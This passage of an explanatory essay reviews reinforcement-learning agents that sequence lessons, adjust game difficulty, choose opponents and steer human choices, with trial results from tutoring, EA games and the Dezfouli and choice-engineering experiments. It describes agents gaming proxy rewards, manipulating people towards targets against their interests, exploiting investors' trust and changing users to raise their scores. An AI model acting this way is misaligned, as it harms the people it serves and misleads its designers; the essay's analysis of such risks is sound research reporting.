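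The system can't observe these three numbers, so it keeps a set of possible students taken from earlier data and gives each one a probability. Suppose it considers only the slow learner above and a fast one with τ = 0.5, each with probability 0.5. If the student makes four attempts at an easy first problem, which has a probability of 0.17 under the model for the slow learner and 0.12 for the fast one, the probability that the student is a slow learner rises to 0.58. A single problem provides little information, so the system began each module with a prediction from data on earlier work, including the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot.

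Chung and colleagues specified by hand which difficulty suits a student at each stage, guided by the educational idea that problems should be challenging but within reach. They rewarded the system for matching these levels, not for exam scores or for lowering E. An easy problem is right until 60% of the gap remains, a medium one until 40% remains, a hard one until 20% remains, and a very hard one after that. The system earns 1 point for the right level and loses 0.25 for each level it is off. For the slow learner, three easy problems shrink the gap to 79%, 62% and then 49% of its original size, so the fourth problem should be medium. The fast learner should get a medium problem after only one easy one. Before each choice, the system simulates 50 possible futures of ten problems for each difficulty level and picks the level with the highest average reward.

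A tutor could exploit this reward by setting only very hard problems. The learner model assumes that harder problems teach more, so after two very hard problems the slow learner would have only 19% of the gap left, and very hard problems would then count as the right difficulty. The tutor would earn 0.25 for the first problem, 0.5 for the second and 1 for each one after that, an average of 0.92 over 15 problems. When the researchers trained a neural network in their simulator as an alternative to the planner, it learned to choose the hardest level every time until they strengthened the penalty for hard problems at the start.

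In simulation, the planner used in the trial averaged 0.94 and a fixed order averaged 0.58. These scores measure agreement with the designers' rule for difficulty and assume their model of learning, so evidence that students learned more has to come from the exam.

That exam was a strong test because students wrote it by hand at their schools, without digital devices. After adjustment for background, the students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the fixed-order group (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Without the adjustment, the difference was about 3.6 points out of 100, and the fixed-order group averaged 31.8.

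The result depends partly on which students are included. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, the main analysis covers 770. The researchers left out 94 who did not complete the exam and 29 flagged for cheating, as planned. They also left out 154 final-year students, whose course was shorter and who had no personalised problems for about the first month, roughly half the course. Including the final-year students lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving them out is reasonable, since they hardly received the treatment and the two groups lost almost equal shares of students overall. But a finding that depends on this decision needs to be replicated. With 770 students, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.2 standard deviations, so the true benefit could easily be smaller than the estimate.

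Chung and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. The calculation assumes that students in a high-performing school system improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, so a gain of 0.15 standard deviations equals half to three quarters of a year. In The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*, Chung called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". The benchmark comes from broad skills that students build up over years, while the gain is a difference in marks on one Python exam, so the score difference is easier to interpret without the conversion.

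Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the personalised group worked longer on each. According to The Hechinger Report, they spent about three minutes more per problem and practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. A statistical analysis of possible causes found that extra time or extra attempts could account for almost all the benefit. But the researchers did not assign practice time at random, so more motivated students may have both practised longer and scored higher. If the extra time did cause the gain, a cheaper way of getting students to practise longer might work equally well.

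The personalised group also received harder problems on average, which is another possible explanation for the result. Chung and colleagues argue against it with data from 28 students in a pilot course, where difficulty was random and had no significant relation to exam scores. But the estimated effect was 0.42 standard deviations per level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36, which is compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to explain the whole result. A comparison group given a fixed but harder sequence would be a better test.

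Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. All the students had volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen a university application, and many had highly educated parents. The trial therefore provides little evidence about students who are behind and unwilling to practise. For those students, which problem comes next may matter less than whether they start it.

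The trial tested the sequencing system as a whole, so it also can't show which part helped. In simulation, the planner's average reward fell only from 0.942 to 0.935 without the features the language model extracted for the initial prediction, and a version that looked one problem ahead instead of ten scored 0.931. A much simpler rule, such as moving students up a level after two quick solutions, might have produced a similar gain. A trial against such a rule would show whether the planning helps enough to justify its added complexity.

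### Training the chatbot itself

In the Taipei course, reinforcement learning chose the difficulty of the problems but did not control the chatbot's replies. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions among three teaching styles and found no meaningful differences in exam scores. A developer can also train the language model itself by reinforcement learning, so that its explanations and hints become actions of a teaching agent.

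Since this takes many conversations, a second language model can play the student. The simulated student tries a problem, talks with the tutor and then tries a new problem alone. The tutor's reward is the student's improvement, perhaps with a penalty for revealing the answer. The problem is that a language model playing a Python beginner has already learned from far more code than any student will read, so it may recover from a mistake after a hint that would leave a real beginner lost. A developer would still need an unaided exam like the one in Taipei to find out whether people learn more.

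## Games that adjust levels, difficulty and opponents

Students usually have a reason to finish a course, but someone playing a puzzle game on a phone can stop at any moment. A company that runs a free game earns money from advertisements and purchases only while people play, so it has a strong reason to adjust the game to each player. Dynamic difficulty adjustment means making a game easier or harder depending on how the player is doing.

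A game can set the layout of a level, the strength and tactics of enemies, the timing of rewards and the choice of opponent. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system, Hamlet, that predicted when a player would run short of supplies and changed the game to prevent it. The fighting game in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting* changes the weight of each enemy tactic. A game can also record every move, loss, retry and purchase, and use these records to estimate the player's skill and chance of quitting. The player's reasons are harder to infer, since someone on a tenth attempt may be enjoying the challenge or about to give up.

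### Planning difficulty over a whole game

Most earlier systems adjusted the game when a player seemed bored or frustrated, and accounted for only the immediate effect. Xue and colleagues, who worked at the game company Electronic Arts (EA), planned over the whole game. They represented a player's progress as a graph in which each point is a level and an attempt number. A player on the third attempt at level 40 can win and move to the first attempt at level 41, lose and move to the fourth attempt at level 40, or quit. They estimated the quit rates from past players, counting anyone who stayed away for seven days as having quit.

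Their objective was the total number of rounds the player would play. Write w for the chance of winning the current round, and q_W and q_L for the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. The expected number of rounds from this point on is

R = 1 + w(1 − q_W)R_next + (1 − w)(1 − q_L)R_retry

where R_next is the expected number from the first attempt at the next level and R_retry the number from another attempt at this one. The program starts at the end of the game and works backwards, choosing the best w at each point.

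Suppose R_next is 20 and R_retry is 18, and that 2% of players quit after a win and 5% after a loss. A win then leads to an average of 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 further rounds and a loss to 0.95 × 18 = 17.1, so the program should make the level as easy as it can. Including the current round, the expected total is 20.0 rounds at a win rate of 0.75 and 18.5 at 0.15. Because R is linear in w, the best setting is always at one end of the permitted range.

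That end can be the hard one. The program counts finishing the game as zero further rounds, so a win on the last level adds no more rounds, while a loss may lead to another attempt. If 5% of players quit after each loss, a player would play that level about 5.2 times on average at a win rate of 0.15, but only 1.3 times at 0.75. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly to stop the program from rushing players to the end with easy levels, but this choice also rewards the program for holding players back just before they finish.

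EA tested the system in a live mobile game in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour. The system controlled difficulty by choosing the random seed, a number from 0 to 99 that determines the starting board. On one level, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest board and 15% on the hardest. The researchers didn't want players to notice the adjustments, because visible help could spoil the satisfaction of winning.

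In a randomised trial, players given adjusted boards played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds a day and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more time playing than players given random boards, depending on the phase of the trial and the type of phone. Revenue did not differ significantly. The trial ran for months on the game's real players, so it is strong evidence that hidden changes in difficulty can keep people playing. It is weaker evidence for the planning method, because giving everyone somewhat easier boards might have produced much of the same gain.

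The trial also documents that EA used seed selection in practice. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises the company's 2019 patent on that technique. *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018) is another EA patent application, for difficulty adjustments that users may be unable to detect. In 2022 Aghdaie and colleagues obtained a patent with the same title through a separate application. The patents and applications show that EA wanted to protect these methods, but not which games, if any, use the particular processes they describe.

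### Changing the reward

The same set of boards can serve different purposes. The table below uses the quit rates from the example above and assumes that players spend an average of 4 cents on help after each loss. The chances of learning a new technique are also invented, assuming that a board teaches most when it is neither trivial nor hopeless.

| Board | Chance of winning | Chance of quitting | Immediate spending | Chance of learning a technique |
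|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 2.75% | 1.0 cent | 4% |
| Medium | 45% | 3.65% | 2.2 cents | 12% |
| Hard | 15% | 4.55% | 3.4 cents | 6% |

An agent rewarded for keeping players would choose the easy board, one rewarded for learning the medium board, and one rewarded for immediate spending the hard board. If the spending agent also counted later revenue, it might switch to the easy board. The hard board earns 2.4 cents more now but loses an extra 1.8% of players, so the easy board is more profitable if each retained player is worth more than about $1.33 in future revenue.

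A large field experiment found that easier boards can raise spending. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, studied about 330,000 players of a free puzzle game. All had passed level 20 and, at some point during the trial, had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company randomly assigned 41.8% of them to receive easier boards whenever their activity was low. For the least active, it doubled the chance that neighbouring pieces would share a colour.

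On the first day, easier boards raised the share of rounds won from 37% to 51%. The share of players who came back within a week rose from 64.3% to 66.8%, and over 30 days the players given easier boards averaged about ten more rounds. They used paid help in a smaller share of rounds (2.0%, compared with 2.3%), but their total spending rose because they played more rounds.

Players of this game also had to wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue past certain points, called gates. Among players who had reached a gate, treated players were more likely to pay than untreated ones. Ascarza and colleagues think recent progress made people more eager to continue. That is plausible, but easier boards also changed which players reached a gate that day, so the treated and untreated players at the gates may have differed in other ways.

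EA's trial had found no change in revenue. Xue and colleagues attributed this to their system retaining players at high risk of quitting, who rarely spend. In the later trial, players at risk of quitting did spend more, so the financial effect probably depends on the game and what it sells. In mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*, a staff member at King, the company behind the game, compares players saved from quitting to compound interest, because they may start spending on later levels.

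### Choosing opponents

In games between people, the opponent is part of the environment. Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair game. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed engagement optimised matchmaking, which pairs players so that as few as possible quit.

Their data from an EA game showed why this might give different pairs. Among players who had lost two games in a row, 5.1% stopped playing for at least a week after a third loss, compared with about 2.7% after a win. Among players who had won two in a row, 4.9% stopped after a loss and 3.7% after a third win. A win therefore seems to matter more to someone who has been losing, although these are averages and don't prove that the results caused people to leave.

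Suppose two strong players have each just lost twice and two weak players have each just won twice. Ignore draws, and assume that a strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time. Matching by skill puts the strong players together and the weak players together. The quit risks add up to 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8 percentage points in the first pair and 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6 in the second, or 16.4 in total. If each strong player meets a weak one instead, the total for each pair is

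0.9 × (2.7 + 4.9) + 0.1 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.7

and the overall total falls to 15.4. The system would choose these pairs even though they raise each weak player's own risk of quitting from 4.3% to 4.8%. It minimises the sum, so it can hand some players a likely defeat in order to keep others.

The system first uses skill ratings to predict the result of each possible match. It then uses each player's last ten matches and how often they have played recently to predict their risk of quitting after a win, a loss or a draw. Each possible pair gets a score equal to the two players' combined risk. Ten players can be paired up in 945 ways, and the number grows very quickly with more players, but a standard algorithm for minimum-weight perfect matching finds the set of pairs with the lowest total risk without checking every option.

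Chen and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with models fitted to 36.9 million real matches. They report that it retained an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. That average excludes the smallest pool they tried, which had 100 players and where their method retained about 1.2% fewer. The test also favoured the method, because the matchmaker chose pairs using the same model that determined who quit in the simulation. With real players, errors in that model would reduce the benefit.

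The paper also gives a gain of 15% over 20 rounds, calculated by compounding the one-round advantage (1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15). Each simulated round drew a new pool of players, so the simulation did not follow anyone from one match to the next. Unlike the difficulty planner, the matchmaker looks only one match ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company could use playing time or spending as the objective instead of retention, but they do not report that EA did so.

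Researchers have continued to study the idea, for example in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*. The closest evidence from a live game is about social groups, not opponents. In Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right*, the developers of one system describe placing promising new players in active groups in a successful mobile game. Rounds played rose by 12% and revenue per new user by 3%, but groups that were already less active became even less so. As in the example of the four players, part of the benefit came from leaving other people worse off.

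### Generating levels

A program can also build new levels instead of choosing among existing boards. For example, it can place the pieces of a level one at a time and be rewarded when the result comes close to a target, such as an even chance that this particular player will win. This requires estimating that chance before anyone has played the level. Xue and colleagues describe Polymorph, an earlier level generator for platform games, whose designers had people play short segments and used the results to model the difficulty of each element and the skill of each player.

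Simulated players can provide such estimates with fewer resources. One method trains reinforcement learning agents to play Angry Birds Dream Blast and uses their play to predict how many people will pass each of 168 levels and how many will quit (Heiskanen and Hämäläinen, 2020). An extended version adds a simulated population whose members differ in skill, persistence and tendency to get bored. These differences matter because many of the less skilled and less patient players quit before level 100, so those who reach it are not a random sample of those who started.

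A generator that relies on simulated players may produce levels that suit the simulation but that people find tedious or impossible. A teaching agent trained on simulated learners has the same weakness. In EA's game, changing only the starting board moved the win rate from 15% to 75%, so even a small misjudgement of a layout could matter. A trial with people could compare generated levels with hand-made levels of the same measured difficulty, to separate the generator's value from the effect of making a game easier.

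### Ordering lessons in Refraction

Educational games have a different purpose but still depend on people choosing to play. In Refraction, players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) built an agent that chose which six of the game's seven early concepts to present, and in what order. The concepts included halves, thirds and spatial reasoning, and each took two to four levels. The agent earned one point for each concept the player completed after the first, and the last point depended on a final test level.

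The agent learned from records of 11,300 players who had received the concepts in random order. To estimate how well a new policy would do, the researchers looked for players who had by chance received the order the policy would have chosen, and gave them extra weight. For example, if there were two choices with two options each, a quarter of the players would match, and each would count four times. This method needs no simulated learner, but it works only for short sequences because few players match a long one.

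It also showed that a more accurate model of the player can lead to worse decisions. The agent's learner model sorted players into hidden states, and models with 15 or 20 states predicted players' behaviour better than a model with ten. But the ten-state model produced the best policy, probably because the larger ones used their capacity on details irrelevant to choosing the next concept.

The researchers then tested four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 per policy. Players with the adaptive order earned 32% more reward than those with a random order or the designers' order, or about one extra level. The designers had playtested their order extensively, but it did no better than random. The best fixed order found in the data was not significantly better than random either. This suggests that adapting to the player helped, but the researchers do not report a direct test of the adaptive order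 against the fixed one.

The trial measured persistence rather than learning. Mandel and colleagues considered a final test impractical because players could leave at any time, so they used completed concepts as a proxy reward. They argue that finishing a concept takes some mastery but acknowledge that players can get through most levels by trial and error. Each extra level gives a player another chance to learn about fractions, but only a separate test could show whether they did.

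### Modelling learning or only quitting

None of the live systems above estimates how each round changes what the player knows. EA's difficulty planner predicts quitting from the level and the number of attempts, so it makes the same prediction for a beginner and an expert who are both on their third attempt at the same level. The matchmaking simulation keeps every player's skill fixed. The rule in Ascarza and colleagues' trial depends only on the number of rounds a person played in the past week. *Flow of the Game* uses a hidden state, as knowledge tracing does, but the state represents how engaged a mobile player is.

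Refraction's agent comes closest to a teaching agent because it updates a hidden state after each concept and uses that state to choose the next one. But the researchers built its inputs by training a neural network to predict when a player would quit, so the states may reflect frustration or boredom as much as knowledge of fractions.

Xue and colleagues cite work by Zook and Riedl that models how players' skills change over time and uses the predictions to adjust difficulty. A system designed to retain players has little need for such a model if quit rates alone predict its reward. It may then keep giving a player easy boards even when a few harder ones would teach them to win unaided.

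Progress within an adjusted game can't show whether players have become better at it. After a month in Ascarza and colleagues' trial, the treated players had reached level 44 on average and the others level 42, but the treated players had also had easier boards. The company could test for improvement by giving both groups the same unadjusted boards and comparing how often they win.

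## Experiments that steer choices towards a target the person did not set

A company that keeps someone playing a game usually offers something the player also wants, at least for the moment. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a teaching agent could move people towards targets that did not benefit them or were against their interests. They call such an agent an adversary, although they also trained one to produce a fair result.

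They fitted a recurrent network to the choices of people who had played a game without interference, trained the agent against it, and then let the agent play with new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the three games, each choice a person made updated the network's memory, which the agent used to decide what came next. These agents earned reward for what people did or for how much money was transferred, whereas the KAIST agent in the two-stage game earned it for changing prediction errors.

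### Hiding rewards

In the first game, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had not. Before each choice, the agent set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, so it couldn't reward only the target.

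The researchers fitted the network to earlier data from 484 people and tested the agent on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. With no preference, they would be expected to choose it 50% of the time.

Players saw only the outcome of the square they chose, and the agent exploited this. It placed the target's rewards on trials when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to find them. Suppose a player has an 80% chance of choosing the target on each of 25 trials. If the agent puts the other square's 25 rewards on those trials, the player will find 25 × 0.2 = 5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 for a player choosing at random.

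In one simulated game, the agent began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated player had settled there, the agent rewarded the target only occasionally, to save rewards for later, and did so more often again when the player strayed. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after finding no reward on the other square, so the agent placed a reward on the other square immediately after each such visit.

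The simulated players chose the target 76.4% of the time, more often than real players did. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those who took the test. They also warn that a network fitted to ordinary play can predict poorly once an agent changes the game.

### Provoking mistakes

People in the first game had no particular reason to avoid the target, but in the second game the agent earned reward for mistakes that people were trying to avoid. On each of the second game's 350 trials, people saw either a common shape, for which they should press the space bar, or a rare one, for which they should not. The agent could change only the order of the shapes, and 90% of the trials had to show the common one.

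This agent received no information about the player. It used simulated games to learn when people tend to make mistakes, then applied the same policy to everyone. People made more mistakes on the rare shape later in the game, so the agent placed more of the rare shapes there. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful.

The 139 people who faced the agent made an average of 11.7 mistakes in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 for the 770 who saw the shapes in random order. That is about 23% more, but only about two extra mistakes. The researchers had recruited the random-order group earlier instead of assigning people to groups at random, so differences between the groups could have contributed. They also excluded anyone with 32 or more mistakes, which limits the result to fairly attentive players. Even so, the experiment suggests that an agent can have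 a small effect on people without collecting data about them as individuals.

### Building trust for profit or for fairness

In the third game, a person played an investor and the agent played a trustee for ten rounds. At the start of each round, the investor received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could pass some or all of them to the trustee. The researchers tripled this amount, and the trustee then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

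Dezfouli and colleagues trained two agents for this game. MAX's reward was the money it kept. FAIR received no reward until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings. Both agents trained against the same network, which the researchers had fitted to data from 232 people who played with a trustee that repaid random shares. MAX then played with 209 new people and FAIR with 155.

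MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR left a significantly smaller earnings gap between the players than MAX or the random trustee did. The paper charts these earnings but doesn't state the amounts. MAX typically began by repaying generously, returning up to 75% even to people who had invested very little, then cut its repayments sharply once people were investing more. It repaid nothing in the last round, when it had no further investment to gain.

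The comparison with the random trustee probably overstates how much MAX gained by steering people. A trustee that chooses each of the five repayments equally often returns half the tripled amount on average, or 1.5 units for every unit invested, so another trustee might earn more just by returning less. A comparison with a simple rule, such as always returning a quarter and then nothing in the last round, would show how much the agent's planning added.

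FAIR also had to plan. If the investor passes on I units and the trustee returns r, the investor ends the round with 20 − I + r and the trustee with 3I − r. The two amounts are equal when

r = 2I − 10 

An investor who passes on 10 units, for example, should get back 10 of the 30, which leaves both players with 20. An investor who passes on fewer than 5 units ends up with more than the trustee even if the trustee repays nothing. FAIR therefore also made high repayments in early rounds to encourage larger investments, and later repaid in proportion to them. An investor could not have told from a generous early repayment which agent they were facing.

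The two agents had the same learner model, training algorithm and possible actions, and differed only in their reward. The same method can therefore serve either purpose, and an outsider would need to know the objective to predict which. An objective based on fairness can also fail to reflect what is good for the investor. An investor who puts in 5 units and gets nothing back ends the round with 15, as does the trustee. That would be a perfect result under FAIR, although the investor could have had 20 by investing nothing.

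### The choice-engineering competition

The game with two squares came from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had announced the year before. The economist Richard Thaler coined the term "choice architecture" for using psychological insights to nudge people's choices. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether quantitative models could nudge choices more effectively, and called the use of such models "choice engineering".

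Contestants designed reward schedules to steer people towards one of two options in a series of 100 choices. Each option had to carry exactly 25 rewards, and people saw only the outcome of the option they chose. In the static track, contestants fixed the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices. The organisers gave each of 3,521 people one schedule, and assigned more people to the schedules that were doing best.

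Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration), a model that combines several behavioral tendencies, including repeating what one has been doing. This schedule did significantly better than schedules based on intuition or on Q-learning, a standard model-free method that keeps a running value for each option.

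However, a design without a quantitative model produced the largest bias in the competition. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this dynamic program, called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and shortened the intervals again towards the end. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program placed the other option's rewards on trials when the person expected a reward from the target, or left them until the end.

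The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Two slightly different versions of RaCaS reached 70.4% and 69.2%, which makes it less likely that RaCaS won by chance. RaCaS beat every entry in both tracks, so the CATIE schedule's win must have been in the static track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' comparisons imply that people chose the target about 65% of the time under the leading static schedule.

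| Design | Basis | Responds to each person | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues' agent | Network fitted to human choices | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Qualitative idea about patterns | Yes | 69.8% |
| Leading static schedule | CATIE model | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | Qualitative ideas about early rewards and habit | No | About 64% |

The last figure comes from *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, who adds that their static schedule did not differ significantly from the winner. Schedules designed by intuition thus came close to the best model in the static track and won the dynamic one. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their agent separately, so the first two rows are not a direct comparison, but they provide no evidence that a network fitted to hundreds of people outperforms a schedule designed by intuition in this game. The network's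 advantage is that researchers can reuse the method in other games without a new idea each time.

A quantitative model also has to match the learner. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a static schedule optimised for Q-learning made Q-learners choose the target 64% of the time. A simple schedule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last achieved 55%, and one optimised for CATIE only 53%. Similarly, Dezfouli and colleagues' agent for people got simulated Q-learners to choose the target just 55.2% of the time, and their agent for Q-learners achieved 58.1% on the network fitted to people.

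### Why people preferred the target

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. But people playing against RaCaS received, on average, roughly 19 rewards in 70 choices of the target (about 27%) and between six and seven in 30 choices of the other option (about 21%). The target therefore seemed to pay more often, so someone who cared only about money would have had some reason to prefer it.

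The researchers recognise that people who avoid an option never discover its rewards, and so keep avoiding it. They also acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictable rewards from a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty. A schedule that rewarded the target equally often but irregularly would help to show the effect of the pattern itself.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardised effect of 1.16 for RaCaS, far larger than the average of 0.04 for nudges in a meta-analysis they cite, which corrected for publication bias. The two numbers measure different things, because RaCaS had 100 chances to influence a choice between two squares that meant nothing to anyone, while a nudge towards healthier food, for example, competes with people's existing tastes and habits.

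### Awareness, resistance and lasting effects

Neither Dezfouli and colleagues nor Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report asking people whether they had noticed the steering. Noticing a pattern may not protect people from being steered by it. The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tried the team's static schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people can mistake a pattern designed to influence them for their own discovery.

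Experiments with AI explanations offer more direct evidence. Researchers modelled how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. The altered explanations changed people's decisions, whether the aim was harmful or benign, and people often noticed nothing odd about them. However, these experiments tested advice, not a series of rewards from which people learn.

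Some people who played against RaCaS kept choosing both options. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest collected 24.6. Exploring late in the game earned more rewards because the program had to use up those remaining on the non-target option. But we can't tell from the choices alone whether these people suspected something, explored out of curiosity or clicked without much thought. The difference was worth only about three cents, so people had little reason to resist. The results are therefore weak evidence of how someone would respond if a wrong choice cost them a month's wages.

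It is also unclear whether the preference would outlast the schedule, because the games ended when the steering did. Testing this would require people to keep playing with rewards that no agent controls. TU Dresden's *Habit-like repetition influences decisions more than previously thought* (2026) reports that past actions affect current decisions more than researchers had assumed. If so, some preference might remain after 70 choices of the same square, even once the person had corrected their estimate of its value.

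One possible defence is to show people what both options paid after every choice, so that an agent could not hide rewards by placing them on the option not chosen. This would not have helped in the other two games, where the agent changed the order of the shapes or the size of the repayments. Dan and Loewenstein suggest extending their competition to games with full feedback, which would test how much agents could still steer choices.

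Language models may be an unreliable substitute for people in such tests. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared language models with 110 people on four tasks of 100 choices each and found that the models share some human biases but learn differently. It did not test steering. Dezfouli and colleagues' agents transferred badly between people and Q-learners, so an agent that fails to steer a language model might still steer a person.

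## How the agent can come to serve the designer instead of the learner

MAX took money from investors because Dezfouli and colleagues gave it that goal. An agent can also work against the learner when nobody intended it to. The designer may want students to learn but choose a proxy reward that only partly reflects learning. The agent may earn more reward by changing what the learner wants. The learner model may also fit most people but be wrong for some. These causes need different remedies. For example, a better test of learning can improve a proxy reward, but it doesn't help if the designer wants students to learn slowly.

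Suppose a company sells a language course for $10 a month, and students leave once they can hold a conversation. One sequence of lessons gets them there in six months, so the company earns $60 per student. A slower sequence takes ten months, and a quarter of the students give up after six, so the company earns an average of 0.75 × $100 + 0.25 × $60 = $90 per student. An agent that predicts its students accurately and maximises revenue, as the company asked, will choose the slower sequence. A game that maximises retention may hold players back in the same way. Competition would help only if students could tell that the course was slow, and a student who takes one course has nothing to compare it with.

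### Practice scores and unaided tests

Now suppose the designer does want students to learn, but rewards the agent for correct practice answers, because these arrive every few minutes and a test comes only once a term. Plan A offers a hint at every step and repeats one type of problem until the student gets it right. Plan B mixes the types and gives hints only after the student has made an attempt. The figures are invented.

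| | Correct in practice | Correct on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 55% |
| Plan B | 75% | 70% |

The agent picks plan A, under which the student scores 15 percentage points lower on the test than under plan B. Adding the test to the reward may not change the agent's choice. If practice has weight w and the test has weight 1 − w, plan A scores 55 + 35w and plan B scores 70 + 5w, so the agent still picks plan A whenever w is above one half.

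A field experiment found a gap of this kind among high-school students in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave students access to chatbots based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes in detail. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

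The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some students practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints but not the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem. For each chatbot, the score in the table is the average score of the students who had neither chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

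| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The reported standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals for the effect on the exam of roughly −10 to −1 points for GPT Base and −3 to +2 points for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's safeguards removed most or all of the harm, but its large gain in practice scores came with little or no gain in learning. An agent rewarded for practice scores would rank the textbook last, although students who used only the textbook did as well on the exam as either GPT group.

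Copying answers from GPT Base probably explains the harm. Students' most common message to it was a request for the answer. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems, as one would expect if students copied the answers without learning the method.

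The experiment shows that an agent would have had an opportunity to exploit practice scores. It doesn't show an agent learning to do so, because the researchers wrote fixed instructions for both chatbots and the students decided what to ask. The exam came straight after practice, so the study measured immediate learning rather than what students remembered months later. GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them from students. GPT Base lacked both safeguards, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

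Asking students how much they had learned would not have exposed the problem, so a designer who replaced practice scores with students' own ratings would still have had a misleading proxy. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

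Later evidence also suggests that chatbots help students finish work more than they help them learn. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", as further evidence that students use AI to avoid the mental effort that learning requires, though the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. OpenAI's randomised study of its own "study mode" found that the benefits varied by subject. In neuroscience, students offered study mode did slightly better on the exam than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

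### Gaining by changing the learner

Practice scores can mislead even if the student's preferences stay the same. When the reward depends on those preferences, the agent can also increase its reward by changing them. For example, a tutor rewarded for the student's rating of each exercise can find exercises that the student enjoys and learns from, or it can get the student used to easy exercises, until anything harder feels unpleasant and easy ones reliably get high ratings.

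*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in content recommendation systems. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which here are the users.

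An agent can have an incentive to influence users without acting on it. The incentive is present if influencing users would raise the agent's score. It is hidden if the learning algorithm would not pick up this behaviour however long it trained, for instance because the algorithm considers only immediate results. A designer may then think the system is safe when only one feature of its training keeps it from influencing users.

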